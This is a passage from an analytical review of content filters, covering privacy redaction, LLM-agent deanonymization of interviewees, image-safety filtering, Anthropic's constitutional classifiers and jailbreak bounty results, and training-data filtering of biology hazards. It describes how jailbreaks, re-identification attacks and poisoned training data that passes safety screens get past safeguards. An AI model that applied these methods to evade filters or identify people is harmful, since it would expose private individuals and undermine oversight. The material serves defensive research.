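
A written rubric can't fill that gap, and it doesn't always increase agreement much. Meisenbacher and colleagues had 13 language models rate the privacy of the same texts that people had rated. Adding a description of each point on the scale raised the models' agreement only from 0.54 to 0.58. Three OpenAI models agreed almost perfectly with one another, at 0.98, but models from one developer could easily share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

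A follow-up, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), trained a small model to rate the privacy sensitivity of text. The model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.74, but its agreement with individual people averaged 0.51, slightly below the 0.54 between pairs of people. The model gives a consistent estimate of the average view, which may be a reasonable basis for a general privacy filter. An average is harder to defend for hazards, because if one expert in eight knows of a danger that the others have missed, the majority label will be wrong.

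Rubrics work best when they replace a broad question with a narrower one, as BioDisclose does by rating how much detail an answer gives. Whoever writes the rubric must then settle the broader question by deciding how much detail is too much, how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely catastrophe, and which researchers should have access. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, in effect let the specialists who made WMDP-Bio decide what counts as hazardous.

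High agreement between labellers, as measured by kappa, is a reason to trust that they followed the rubric, but not that its author chose the right threshold. For a hazard filter, a developer should probably have several experts label the borderline documents separately and keep each expert's label. If the experts split evenly on a document, a single agreed label would hide that removing the document was a choice about how much risk to accept.

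## Rewording, partial mentions and inference

Even with perfect labels, a filter has to recognise sensitive information however a writer expresses it. For example, a form might show a customer's birth date of 4 July 1990 as "04/07/90", or give only part of it, such as "July 1990". In an email, the customer might write, "I turned thirty on Independence Day, in the first summer of the pandemic." That sentence gives the full date of birth, but no ordinary date pattern would match it.

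A reader can also infer personal data that a text never states. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post whose writer complains about traffic at a roundabout near "the Industrial Area", found the mall crowded before the sunset prayer, and paid 28 of an unnamed currency for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. Together these details point strongly to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch a sports ceremony, which suggests a birth year between about 1992 and 2005. Each detail is harmless alone, and a tool that masks names and birth dates would remove almost nothing from the post.

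### Partial mentions

Detectors can learn the different ways of writing a personal detail fairly easily, because people can list most of them. For the REDACT benchmark, four annotators working with Vats and colleagues compiled 4,127 patterns, with help from a language model, for writing 51 types of personal detail in 25 languages. Vats and colleagues describe the list as broad but not exhaustive.

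Presidio, which is built on narrower patterns, found almost none of REDACT's partial mentions, whereas the two large language models found about four in five. The language models also had the highest scores in all 25 languages. This suggests that better detectors can catch most partial mentions. However, nobody could compile a similar catalogue of ways to hint at a birthday.

### From harmless details to a name

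Privacy researchers have long known that harmless details can identify people in combination. Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations (80 × 365 × 2), and most US postal codes have far fewer residents than that, so most people share their combination with nobody else in their postal code.

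Sweeney's method needed data in tables. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation or income from scattered cues in ordinary prose. A skilled investigator could often do the same, so the main change was the lower cost. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools that warn users about personal data before they send a message catch the name of a city but are much less effective when a landmark identifies the city.

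Lermen and colleagues tried to find people's names rather than infer their attributes. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed direct identifiers, such as account names and personal web addresses, but kept details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per person.

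Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are easier to find because they are not trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other users. Even if it does, precision would be lower for them. If the agent could identify only 10% of these users and still guessed wrongly for 7%, fewer than 60% of its answers would be right.

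Some of the best evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025, after redacting certain details. In them, 1,250 professionals talk about how they use AI. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on 24 of the interviews with scientists, which identified six of the interviewees. Lermen and colleagues put names to 11 of 33 scientists and judged nine of the names correct, though only the scientists themselves could confirm them.

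Those scientists were unusually easy to trace because they had described research that also appears in published papers. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a better estimate of the average risk from this release, although a stronger model might find more people.

### What is left after redaction

Real interviews seldom come with a confirmed answer, so Wen and Li also built a test set of 822 synthetic interviews. Each uses public details about a real person who had discussed their identity openly on Reddit. A language model was told to write the interviews so that they hinted at direct identifiers without stating them, and reviewers removed any names that remained.

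The team then altered 143 of the transcripts in several ways. They had chosen only transcripts that at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified. The table shows how often the 12 succeeded on average:

| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
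| Redaction of passages chosen by a specially trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the transcripts, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Wen and Li attribute this to ordinary phrasing, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Low recall on Presidio's own categories is probably not the main reason, since reviewers had already removed the names, leaving little for it to find. Paraphrasing helped, but the new wording still described the same career.

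Even false details did not always prevent identification. Several models treated contradictions between the details as transcription errors and did not change their original identification.

The specially trained model used records of earlier attacks, including what the attacking models had searched for, to learn which passages to remove. It removed about six times as much text as Presidio, so some of its advantage may come from removing more. Still, the result suggests that a detector can learn to find identifying passages that belong to no fixed category. A biology filter couldn't safely be trained the same way, because someone would first have to create similar records by successfully obtaining dangerous knowledge.

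*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested redaction on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio's redaction, three attacking models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the 53. AURA, the paper's own method, uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the interviewee, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. With the fullest versions of AURA, the attackers identified between 0 and 7. Some of the drop from 53 may be chance, because an attack that succeeded once might fail the next time even without redaction.

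AURA's protection also removed information from the interviews. The team tested whether a reader could still recover pairs of facts, one about the interviewee's background and one about what they said. Presidio preserved 95.6% of the pairs, while the fullest versions of AURA preserved 72% to 76%. Another method replaces words partly at random, which gives a mathematical privacy guarantee. At its strictest setting, it left nobody identifiable but preserved none of the pairs.

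Re-identification is only one measure of what redaction leaves. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much an attacker could learn about someone from a redacted collection. Their attacker already knows three random facts about a person, in different words from the original record, and uses them to find the best-matching redacted record. The privacy score is

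$$\text{privacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(x_i,\, L(\tilde{x}_i, D)\big)$$

where *x*ᵢ is a person's original record, *x̃*ᵢ is what the attacker knows, *D* is the redacted collection, and *L* picks the matching record. The distance *μ* runs from 0, when the match gives away everything in the original, to 1, when it gives away nothing. A language model judges the distance by meaning. The usual measures of shared wording would count a reworded fact as safely removed. *RedacBench* (2026) also works with facts, annotating 8,053 propositions in 514 texts.

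Xin and colleagues found that 74% of the information in medical descriptions could still be inferred after a commercial tool from Microsoft had removed the personal data. Anyone who can match a record to a person therefore learns most of what the record contains, but the 74% is not the share of patients an attacker could identify. The descriptions came from medical exam questions, and much of what remained was presumably symptoms and history, which a tool for removing identifiers is supposed to leave.

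### Why a scientific idea has no fixed form

A scientific idea can be worded in many ways, whereas a phone number has the same digits in any document or language. For example, one text might say that ascorbic acid deficiency impairs collagen synthesis, while another might describe sailors whose gums bled and whose old wounds reopened after months without fresh fruit. Both are about scurvy, though they share no technical terms.

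Biology filters therefore have to work across genres, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They produced about three rewrites of each proxy paper and kept them in the same data split, so that the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on.

The published counts give a rough measure of how well the word list works when the genre changes. The test included 2,444 original proxy papers and 7,338 rewrites, and the list's recall over both was 98.02%, so it missed about 194 documents. Even if all of these were rewrites, its recall on rewrites would be 97.4%. That is encouraging, but a language model's rewrite may stay closer to the paper than a real lecture on the same subject would.

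False alarms varied much more with genre, because the word list flags harmless biology papers far more often than harmless web pages. A score measured on one kind of text can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when recall stays about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues trained on English web text, so their results don't show how well the approach would work in other languages. Personal-data detection gives some reason for caution, because Uppala found that Privacy Filter scored far lower in Ukrainian and Persian than in English, even though names and addresses have much the same role in every language.

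### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave documents from which someone could infer it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, had unusually viscous blood. He proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, a link that neither set of papers had made. If a language model can combine permitted biology documents in the same way, removing the documents that state a hazardous conclusion may not keep the model from reaching it.

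The argument holds only if the permitted documents contain enough to settle the conclusion and the model can put the pieces together. Neither is certain. Many biological facts don't follow from other facts, and someone had to discover them in a laboratory. Swanson's idea was only a hypothesis until doctors tried it on patients.

O'Brien and colleagues' results partly test whether a model can deduce filtered information from related pieces left in its training data. The strictest filter is a poor test because it also removed about half of the ordinary biology papers, and many of those pieces with them. The version that used a classifier in both phases kept more harmless biology, and the model trained on that data still scored close to chance on the WMDP-Bio questions without answer options. Deduction could explain some of its better score on the multiple-choice version, but so could skill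 at ruling out unlikely answers.

These models apparently did not reassemble the missing knowledge, but they were poorly equipped to do so because they were small and had not received the formal instruction training that models usually get before they serve as chatbots or agents. The test without answer options also gives a model no room to reason in steps, so although it is a good test of recall, it is a weak test of what a model could work out.

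The study of protein language models gives some evidence that models can learn about excluded material from permitted data. Even when the training data contained no viral proteins, larger models made better predictions for viral proteins than smaller ones did, though the improvement with size was only a little over a third of that in unfiltered models.

Personal-data research suggests that more reasoning helps models identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, raising the reasoning effort from minimal to high increased correct identifications from 24.8% to 38.7% for GPT-5 Mini and from 38.9% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But identifying an interviewee mostly depends on finding the right page. Once the person appeared in a search result, the models gave the right name in 91.2% of cases. The answer already existed, and the model could check it against the transcript. A model trying to deduce a missing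 scientific fact might have no page to find and no way to check its guess.

The argument is therefore plausible but has little direct support. It is strongest for conclusions that follow from well-known principles and weakest for facts that depend on a particular experiment. The public results don't rule it out for the leading models, because they come from smaller ones.

### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

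An experiment with image generators shows how much unwanted output can survive careful filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on several sets of pictures. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were attempts to get unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones.

| Training pictures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
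| 9.6% flagged as unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% flagged (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |

Filtering reduced unsafe outputs but left most of them. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed could hardly account for the 16.6%. The team checked the set that the main classifier had passed and found that only 1.0% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers.

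Another possible source is the text encoder, a separate component that turns the prompt into numbers. It was trained earlier, and the picture filter did not affect it. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced it with an encoder designed for safety, unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, so the original encoder had caused some of the problem. They suspect that much of the rest comes from the image model's ability to compose unsafe scenes from safe parts, though they reached this explanation by ruling out others, not by observing the process directly.

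The result makes the argument about assembling biology more believable, but the comparison has limits. The prompt describes the unsafe scene, so the user supplies the combination and the model only has to draw it. With ordinary, safe prompts, about 1% of the outputs counted as unsafe whatever the training set. Hazardous biological text also has to be correct to be useful, while an unsafe picture doesn't have to be accurate.

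Lowering the share of unsafe training pictures clearly reduced nudity and sexual content but had no consistent effect on hate and self-harm. The team suggests that a model needs examples to learn what a body looks like, but that whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering removes precise facts better than general tendencies. If both teams are right, specific biological findings should be easier to filter out than the ability to reason about biology.

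### The better guide for biology

Among privacy results, re-identification rates after redaction are a better guide for developers of biology filters than scores for detecting marked spans. Re-identification rates measure what someone can still learn, which is also what a biology filter is meant to limit. An interviewee can remain as easy to identify as before even when a detector finds every marked span in the interview. High span scores are little evidence that a detector handles rewording or inference unless the benchmark's labels cover them.

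Span scores are still useful for judging the filter's lookup components, such as O'Brien and colleagues' word list, and can show whether a detector handles abbreviations and misspellings. But for a developer, the drop from 75.1% to 62.0% after Presidio's masking would be more instructive than any F1 score from the privacy literature.

The percentages probably don't carry over to biology filtering. Redaction removes a few words and leaves the rest of the document, including the remaining clues. Most biology filters remove the whole document, so a model would have to learn the same information from elsewhere in its training data. The re-identification results apply more directly to filters that delete individual tokens, like those Rathi and Radford tested. The results may also overstate the danger for biology in general, because a name is usually somewhere on the web and a missing experimental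 result may not be.

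## Filters on live conversations and deliberate attempts to defeat them

Most of the text discussed so far came from people who weren't thinking about filters. A live filter also has to handle users who want to get past it and who, when they see a request fail, can send another a few seconds later.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic published the method behind its live filters in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. The list needs both, because without the allowed content the filter refuses too many harmless requests.

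A language model with no safety training then writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and another model writes simulated attacks. The team adds harmless text from paid contractors and trains two classifiers on the mixture, one for prompts and one for answers.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the answer classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training loss adds up the errors of all these estimates:

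$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here *y* is the label of the complete text, *p* is the estimate of that label after the first *T′* of the text's *T* tokens, and BCE is a standard penalty for confident wrong guesses. The first term is the loss for predicting the next token, which the team keeps as a regulariser.

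This method doesn't need a restricted collection of expert-labelled papers like the one O'Brien and colleagues used. But its labels depend on how a language model interprets a rubric, the constitution.

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, the first of which was a prototype. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

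The second system, designed for everyday use, covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% come from tests of different filters, so the 2025 results don't show that one filter could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users' requests.

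### A cheaper second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter with people and on real traffic. Its main change was to judge each answer together with the prompt that produced it. A single classifier that did this used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team looked for ways to reduce it.

The largest saving came from a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability:

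$$p = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big)$$

Here *ψ* is the activations at token *t*, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In the team's example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a harmless answer.

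In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system refuses 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those that reach the classifier. The probe has the same role as the word list in O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

OpenAI also uses two stages. Its GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes the first as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether a conversation concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for jailbreak attempts.

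The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative running cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
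| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as it did in 2025, the newest system would add less than 1%.

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, the paper's headline comparison, is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

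The gain in robustness is the least certain of the three. At the older design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries should yield about 3.7. Even if the new filter were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Between the second and third designs, the team also replaced four of the campaign's eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants more help, which may have made the later filters look worse than they were.

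Bounty hunters are also not the strongest opponents. No participant found an attack on the third design that got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. The newest system's 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore good evidence that it can withstand capable amateurs and professionals working for a reward, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a specialist team.

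Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack lowered a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker without training might not notice which answers were wrong. But the team finds the drop in quality only slightly reassuring, because it varied so much between the two attacks.

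### Refusals and weaker answers

A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million queries. That is negligible for most users, but the refusals won't be spread evenly. If 1% of queries concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, one biology query in 20 would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

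Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false alarms for its more capable Fable models. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. It also doubted that a filter could cleanly separate good uses from bad ones, which can require the same knowledge. For example, to develop the high blood pressure drug captopril, scientists had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

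The system passes a blocked query to a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8 and now Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model's test scores resembled those of Opus 4.8 wherever the filters triggered. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a broad filter easier to justify.

Tech Jack Solutions, citing early data from Anthropic, reports that any such switch occurs in under 5% of sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If both figures hold for the same traffic, biology-related switches now occur in fewer than 0.75% of sessions.

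Anthropic gives no matching figure for recall, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. At least some of the reduction comes from a narrower definition of what to block, since the company says that the constitution now exempts more benign uses. A better classifier might also have contributed.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Researchers can apply for looser filters through a verification programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that vetted users get the same model under another name, Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safeguards. Verification is one way to establish who is asking, which the text of a message can't show. Anthropic's product page for the newest version,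 *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the same arrangement.

### Redacting prompts and stopping leaks

Companies use similar filters to keep personal data from reaching an outside chatbot. Redaction software finds personal data in an employee's prompt and replaces it with placeholders before sending the prompt. Some tools then put the real values back into the chatbot's answer, so the employee hardly notices the change.

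Tools of this kind earned the perfect scores in Yashwant and colleagues' résumé test, though real prompts would be harder than simple, machine-made résumés. Hsu and Berlin's test was closer to live use because they limited their detector's false alarms to 0.1% of real chatbot conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues happened to choose a similar limit, setting the classifiers in most of their comparisons to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers of both kinds of live filter thus start from how many interruptions users will tolerate and then see how much the filter catches. That number should be higher for redaction, where a mistake hides a word and the chatbot still answers.

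Data-loss prevention (DLP) products look for personal data and any other confidential material leaving a company, such as contracts, source code or customer lists. They can block a transfer, warn the employee or alert a security team. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues that these products are not keeping up with chatbots. It says that most of their detection still relies on regular expressions or keywords, although sensitivity depends on context.

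That criticism suggests DLP may be a closer match for hazardous biology than ordinary redaction is. A plan for an unannounced product has no fixed format, and it uses the same vocabulary as the company's published brochures. Whether an employee may send it depends on the recipient. But a company has an advantage over a biology filter's developer because it owns the original documents and can mark them confidential in advance.

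### Different opponents

A customer who writes a phone number in a support ticket wants the shop to read it. The customer may mistype the number or format it oddly but isn't trying to hide it, so a large sample of ordinary tickets is a fair test of the detector. A privacy attacker usually works from the clues left in the redacted text after its release.

A user asking about hazardous biology may be trying to defeat the filter, and can use each refusal to revise the next request. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors also present dangerous work as ordinary research. In those cases, the filter may interpret the text correctly but misclassify its purpose.

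Some people try to hide personal or company data from a detector. An employee leaving for a competitor may want to take the customer list and probably knows that the company scans outgoing files. A seller on an online marketplace that charges commission has a reason to slip a phone number past the site's filter. Recall on ordinary tickets is weak evidence of how well a detector would do in either case. REDACT's obfuscated items don't provide better evidence, because nobody wrote them to deceive a detector. An employer at least knows who its insiders are, and can investigate them in ways that an AI company can't investigate an anonymous customer.

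People can also deliberately try to defeat training-data filters. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can be written to pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Most people who ask about biology are students, patients or scientists, and very few are trying to get past a filter. A live hazard filter therefore needs two separate tests, one for false alarms among ordinary users and one for recall against people trying to evade it. Personal-data benchmarks usually measure precision and recall on the same texts. A biology benchmark built the same way would measure recall only on undisguised hazardous requests, which are easier to detect.

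Someone trying to identify an interviewee from a published transcript can work in private for years, and the publisher never sees the failed attempts. Attempts to defeat a live filter all pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can observe them. Developers lose this ability when they publish a model's weights, so it matters how well filtered models resist further training.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

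If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a filter stops 99% of attempts (*q* = 1%), a person who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Anthropic's red-team totals imply much smaller values of *q*, 13 in 695,000 for the oldest design in the table and 1 in 198,000 for the newest.

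| Attempts | Oldest design | Newest design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 40% |

These percentages are only illustrations. The value for the newest design is based on a single success, defined as an attack that works on most of the eight questions. One useful answer would presumably be easier to get, but it would help an attacker less. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The company acknowledges that it would be less confident in its safeguards if one short session were enough.

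Real attempts are not independent either. People tend to try variations on one idea, and if the first fails, the next will probably fail too, so the formula overstates the danger in this respect. But people also learn from failure, which raises *q* as they go, and a method that one person finds can spread to others who have made no attempts.

Attackers also vary in skill, which an average value of *q* hides. Suppose that nine attackers in ten can never succeed, while the tenth succeeds on 10% of attempts. The average *q* is again 1%. After 100 attempts each, a randomly chosen attacker has about a 10% chance of having succeeded, not the 63% expected if every attacker had the average *q*, but the skilled attacker is almost certain to have succeeded. Preventing a catastrophe depends on the skilled attacker's chance of success, which is hard to estimate from an average over hundreds of bounty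 hunters.

The filter also changes. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and says that an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. It can train its classifiers on their attacks, so some of the repeated attempts help the defender.

### What account monitoring adds

The formula also assumes that failures are free. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a probability *d* that the company closes the account for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

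$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,d}$$

With *q* at 1% and *d* at 5%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 17%, however many attempts they are willing to make. Without the risk of a ban, it would approach 100%. The bounty results don't reflect the effect of bans, because participants receive accounts specifically to attack the filter. How much bans help in practice depends on whether they keep attackers from returning, and so on how well the company can identify its customers.

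A company can't ban people just for triggering the filter. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless queries should expect one refusal. If 5% of refusals led to a ban, the company would close about 25 accounts per million queries, and most of them would probably belong to harmless users. The company therefore has to look for patterns across many messages, which requires stored conversations and human reviewers.

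In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run more powerful classifiers over past conversations to spot jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". But Anthropic now requires customers of its Fable models, by default, to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Anthropic's September threat-intelligence report (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. With one exception, none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes the company as saying that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Such cases show that monitoring finds some determined misusers, but they can't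 show what share it finds.

### Conversations the filter never checked

Published red-team results apply to a filter that is switched on, but some users have permission to work without one. Anthropic's February report mentions a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a service for US government staff with security clearances, and a few hundred other people.

Other gaps were accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A software setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of what would have been blocked.

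Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused harm, but also thinks its existence makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. A personal-data filter could fail in the same way, and no test of its recall would reveal the failure.

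The review also gives a rare but rough indication of the base rate. Sixty-two transcripts in 133 million exchanges is fewer than one per two million, and none was clearly misuse. The newest filter refuses about 500 queries per million. Contractors doing assigned work are not typical users, and the filter covers more than biology, but the gap between the two rates is wide enough to suggest that nearly everyone the filter stops is harmless.

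## Whether a better detector gives a safer model

A developer that finds a weakness in a live filter can retrain the filter without changing the model. But if a training-data filter misses documents, the model learns from them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer may not discover that its filtering was ineffective until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Developers therefore have to choose a filter largely by its detection score, which makes sense only if the score predicts what the trained model will know.

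### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting CBRN text. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used names from a list. The two most accurate both relied on a constitution like the one behind Anthropic's live filters. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution in its prompt, and the other was a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

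The prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96 on the test documents, and the fine-tuned one had 0.94. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team ran the fine-tuned classifier on it instead. In one variant, they added the prompted classifier as a second stage. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data, adding examples from a larger pool so that every model was trained on the same number. They tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

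The fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score for hazardous knowledge. When the classifier with the best F1 was added, the score rose slightly instead of falling.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic test documents. Harm may also be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The first is easy to believe, since every test document answered a single exam question, while a web page may be a long review with one sensitive paragraph. The second can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of prompt did best on the test documents.

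The two-stage design may also have contributed. If the second classifier could only clear documents that the first had flagged, the two together would have removed fewer documents than the first alone. That would explain a weaker filter, but it would hardly explain a higher score than with no filter, so the small rise may be noise.

A filter with a higher F1 score can also miss more of the target material. Suppose, as an invented example, that one filter has 98% recall and 90.3% precision, for an F1 of 0.94, and another has 93% recall and 99.2% precision, for an F1 of 0.96. The second filter scores higher but misses 7% of the target material rather than 2%, which leaves three and a half times as much for the model to learn from.

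The fine-tuned classifier reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the advantage over guessing that survived was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

This is the source of the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports, which amounts to about three questions in a hundred. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Filtering also had little accuracy to remove, because the unfiltered model scored lower on the biology questions than it would have by always picking the longest answer. Still, the reduction is similar to the roughly 40% that O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter achieved on multiple-choice questions, and it came with no significant drop in general knowledge, science, prose or code.

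Staff also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove. This checks the filter's precision but doesn't cover the documents it missed.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and they had a clearer effect to measure. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They counted symptoms, treatments, immunology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry or public health.

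They expressed the result as a slowdown. If a filtered model used an amount of compute *C* and ended with a prediction error *L* on medical text, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

where *C*₀(*L*) is the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the best token filter, which replaced each medical token with a marker. In other words, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

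The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks because it depends on extending a trend line past the smallest model tested. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with roughly the square of the size, and the smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. A model with 1/7,000 of the compute would be smaller than any in the comparison. The figure of 30 doesn't depend on this kind of extrapolation.

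Other tests leave little doubt that the effect is large. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One token-filtered model's answer to a question about how adults usually get botulism listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

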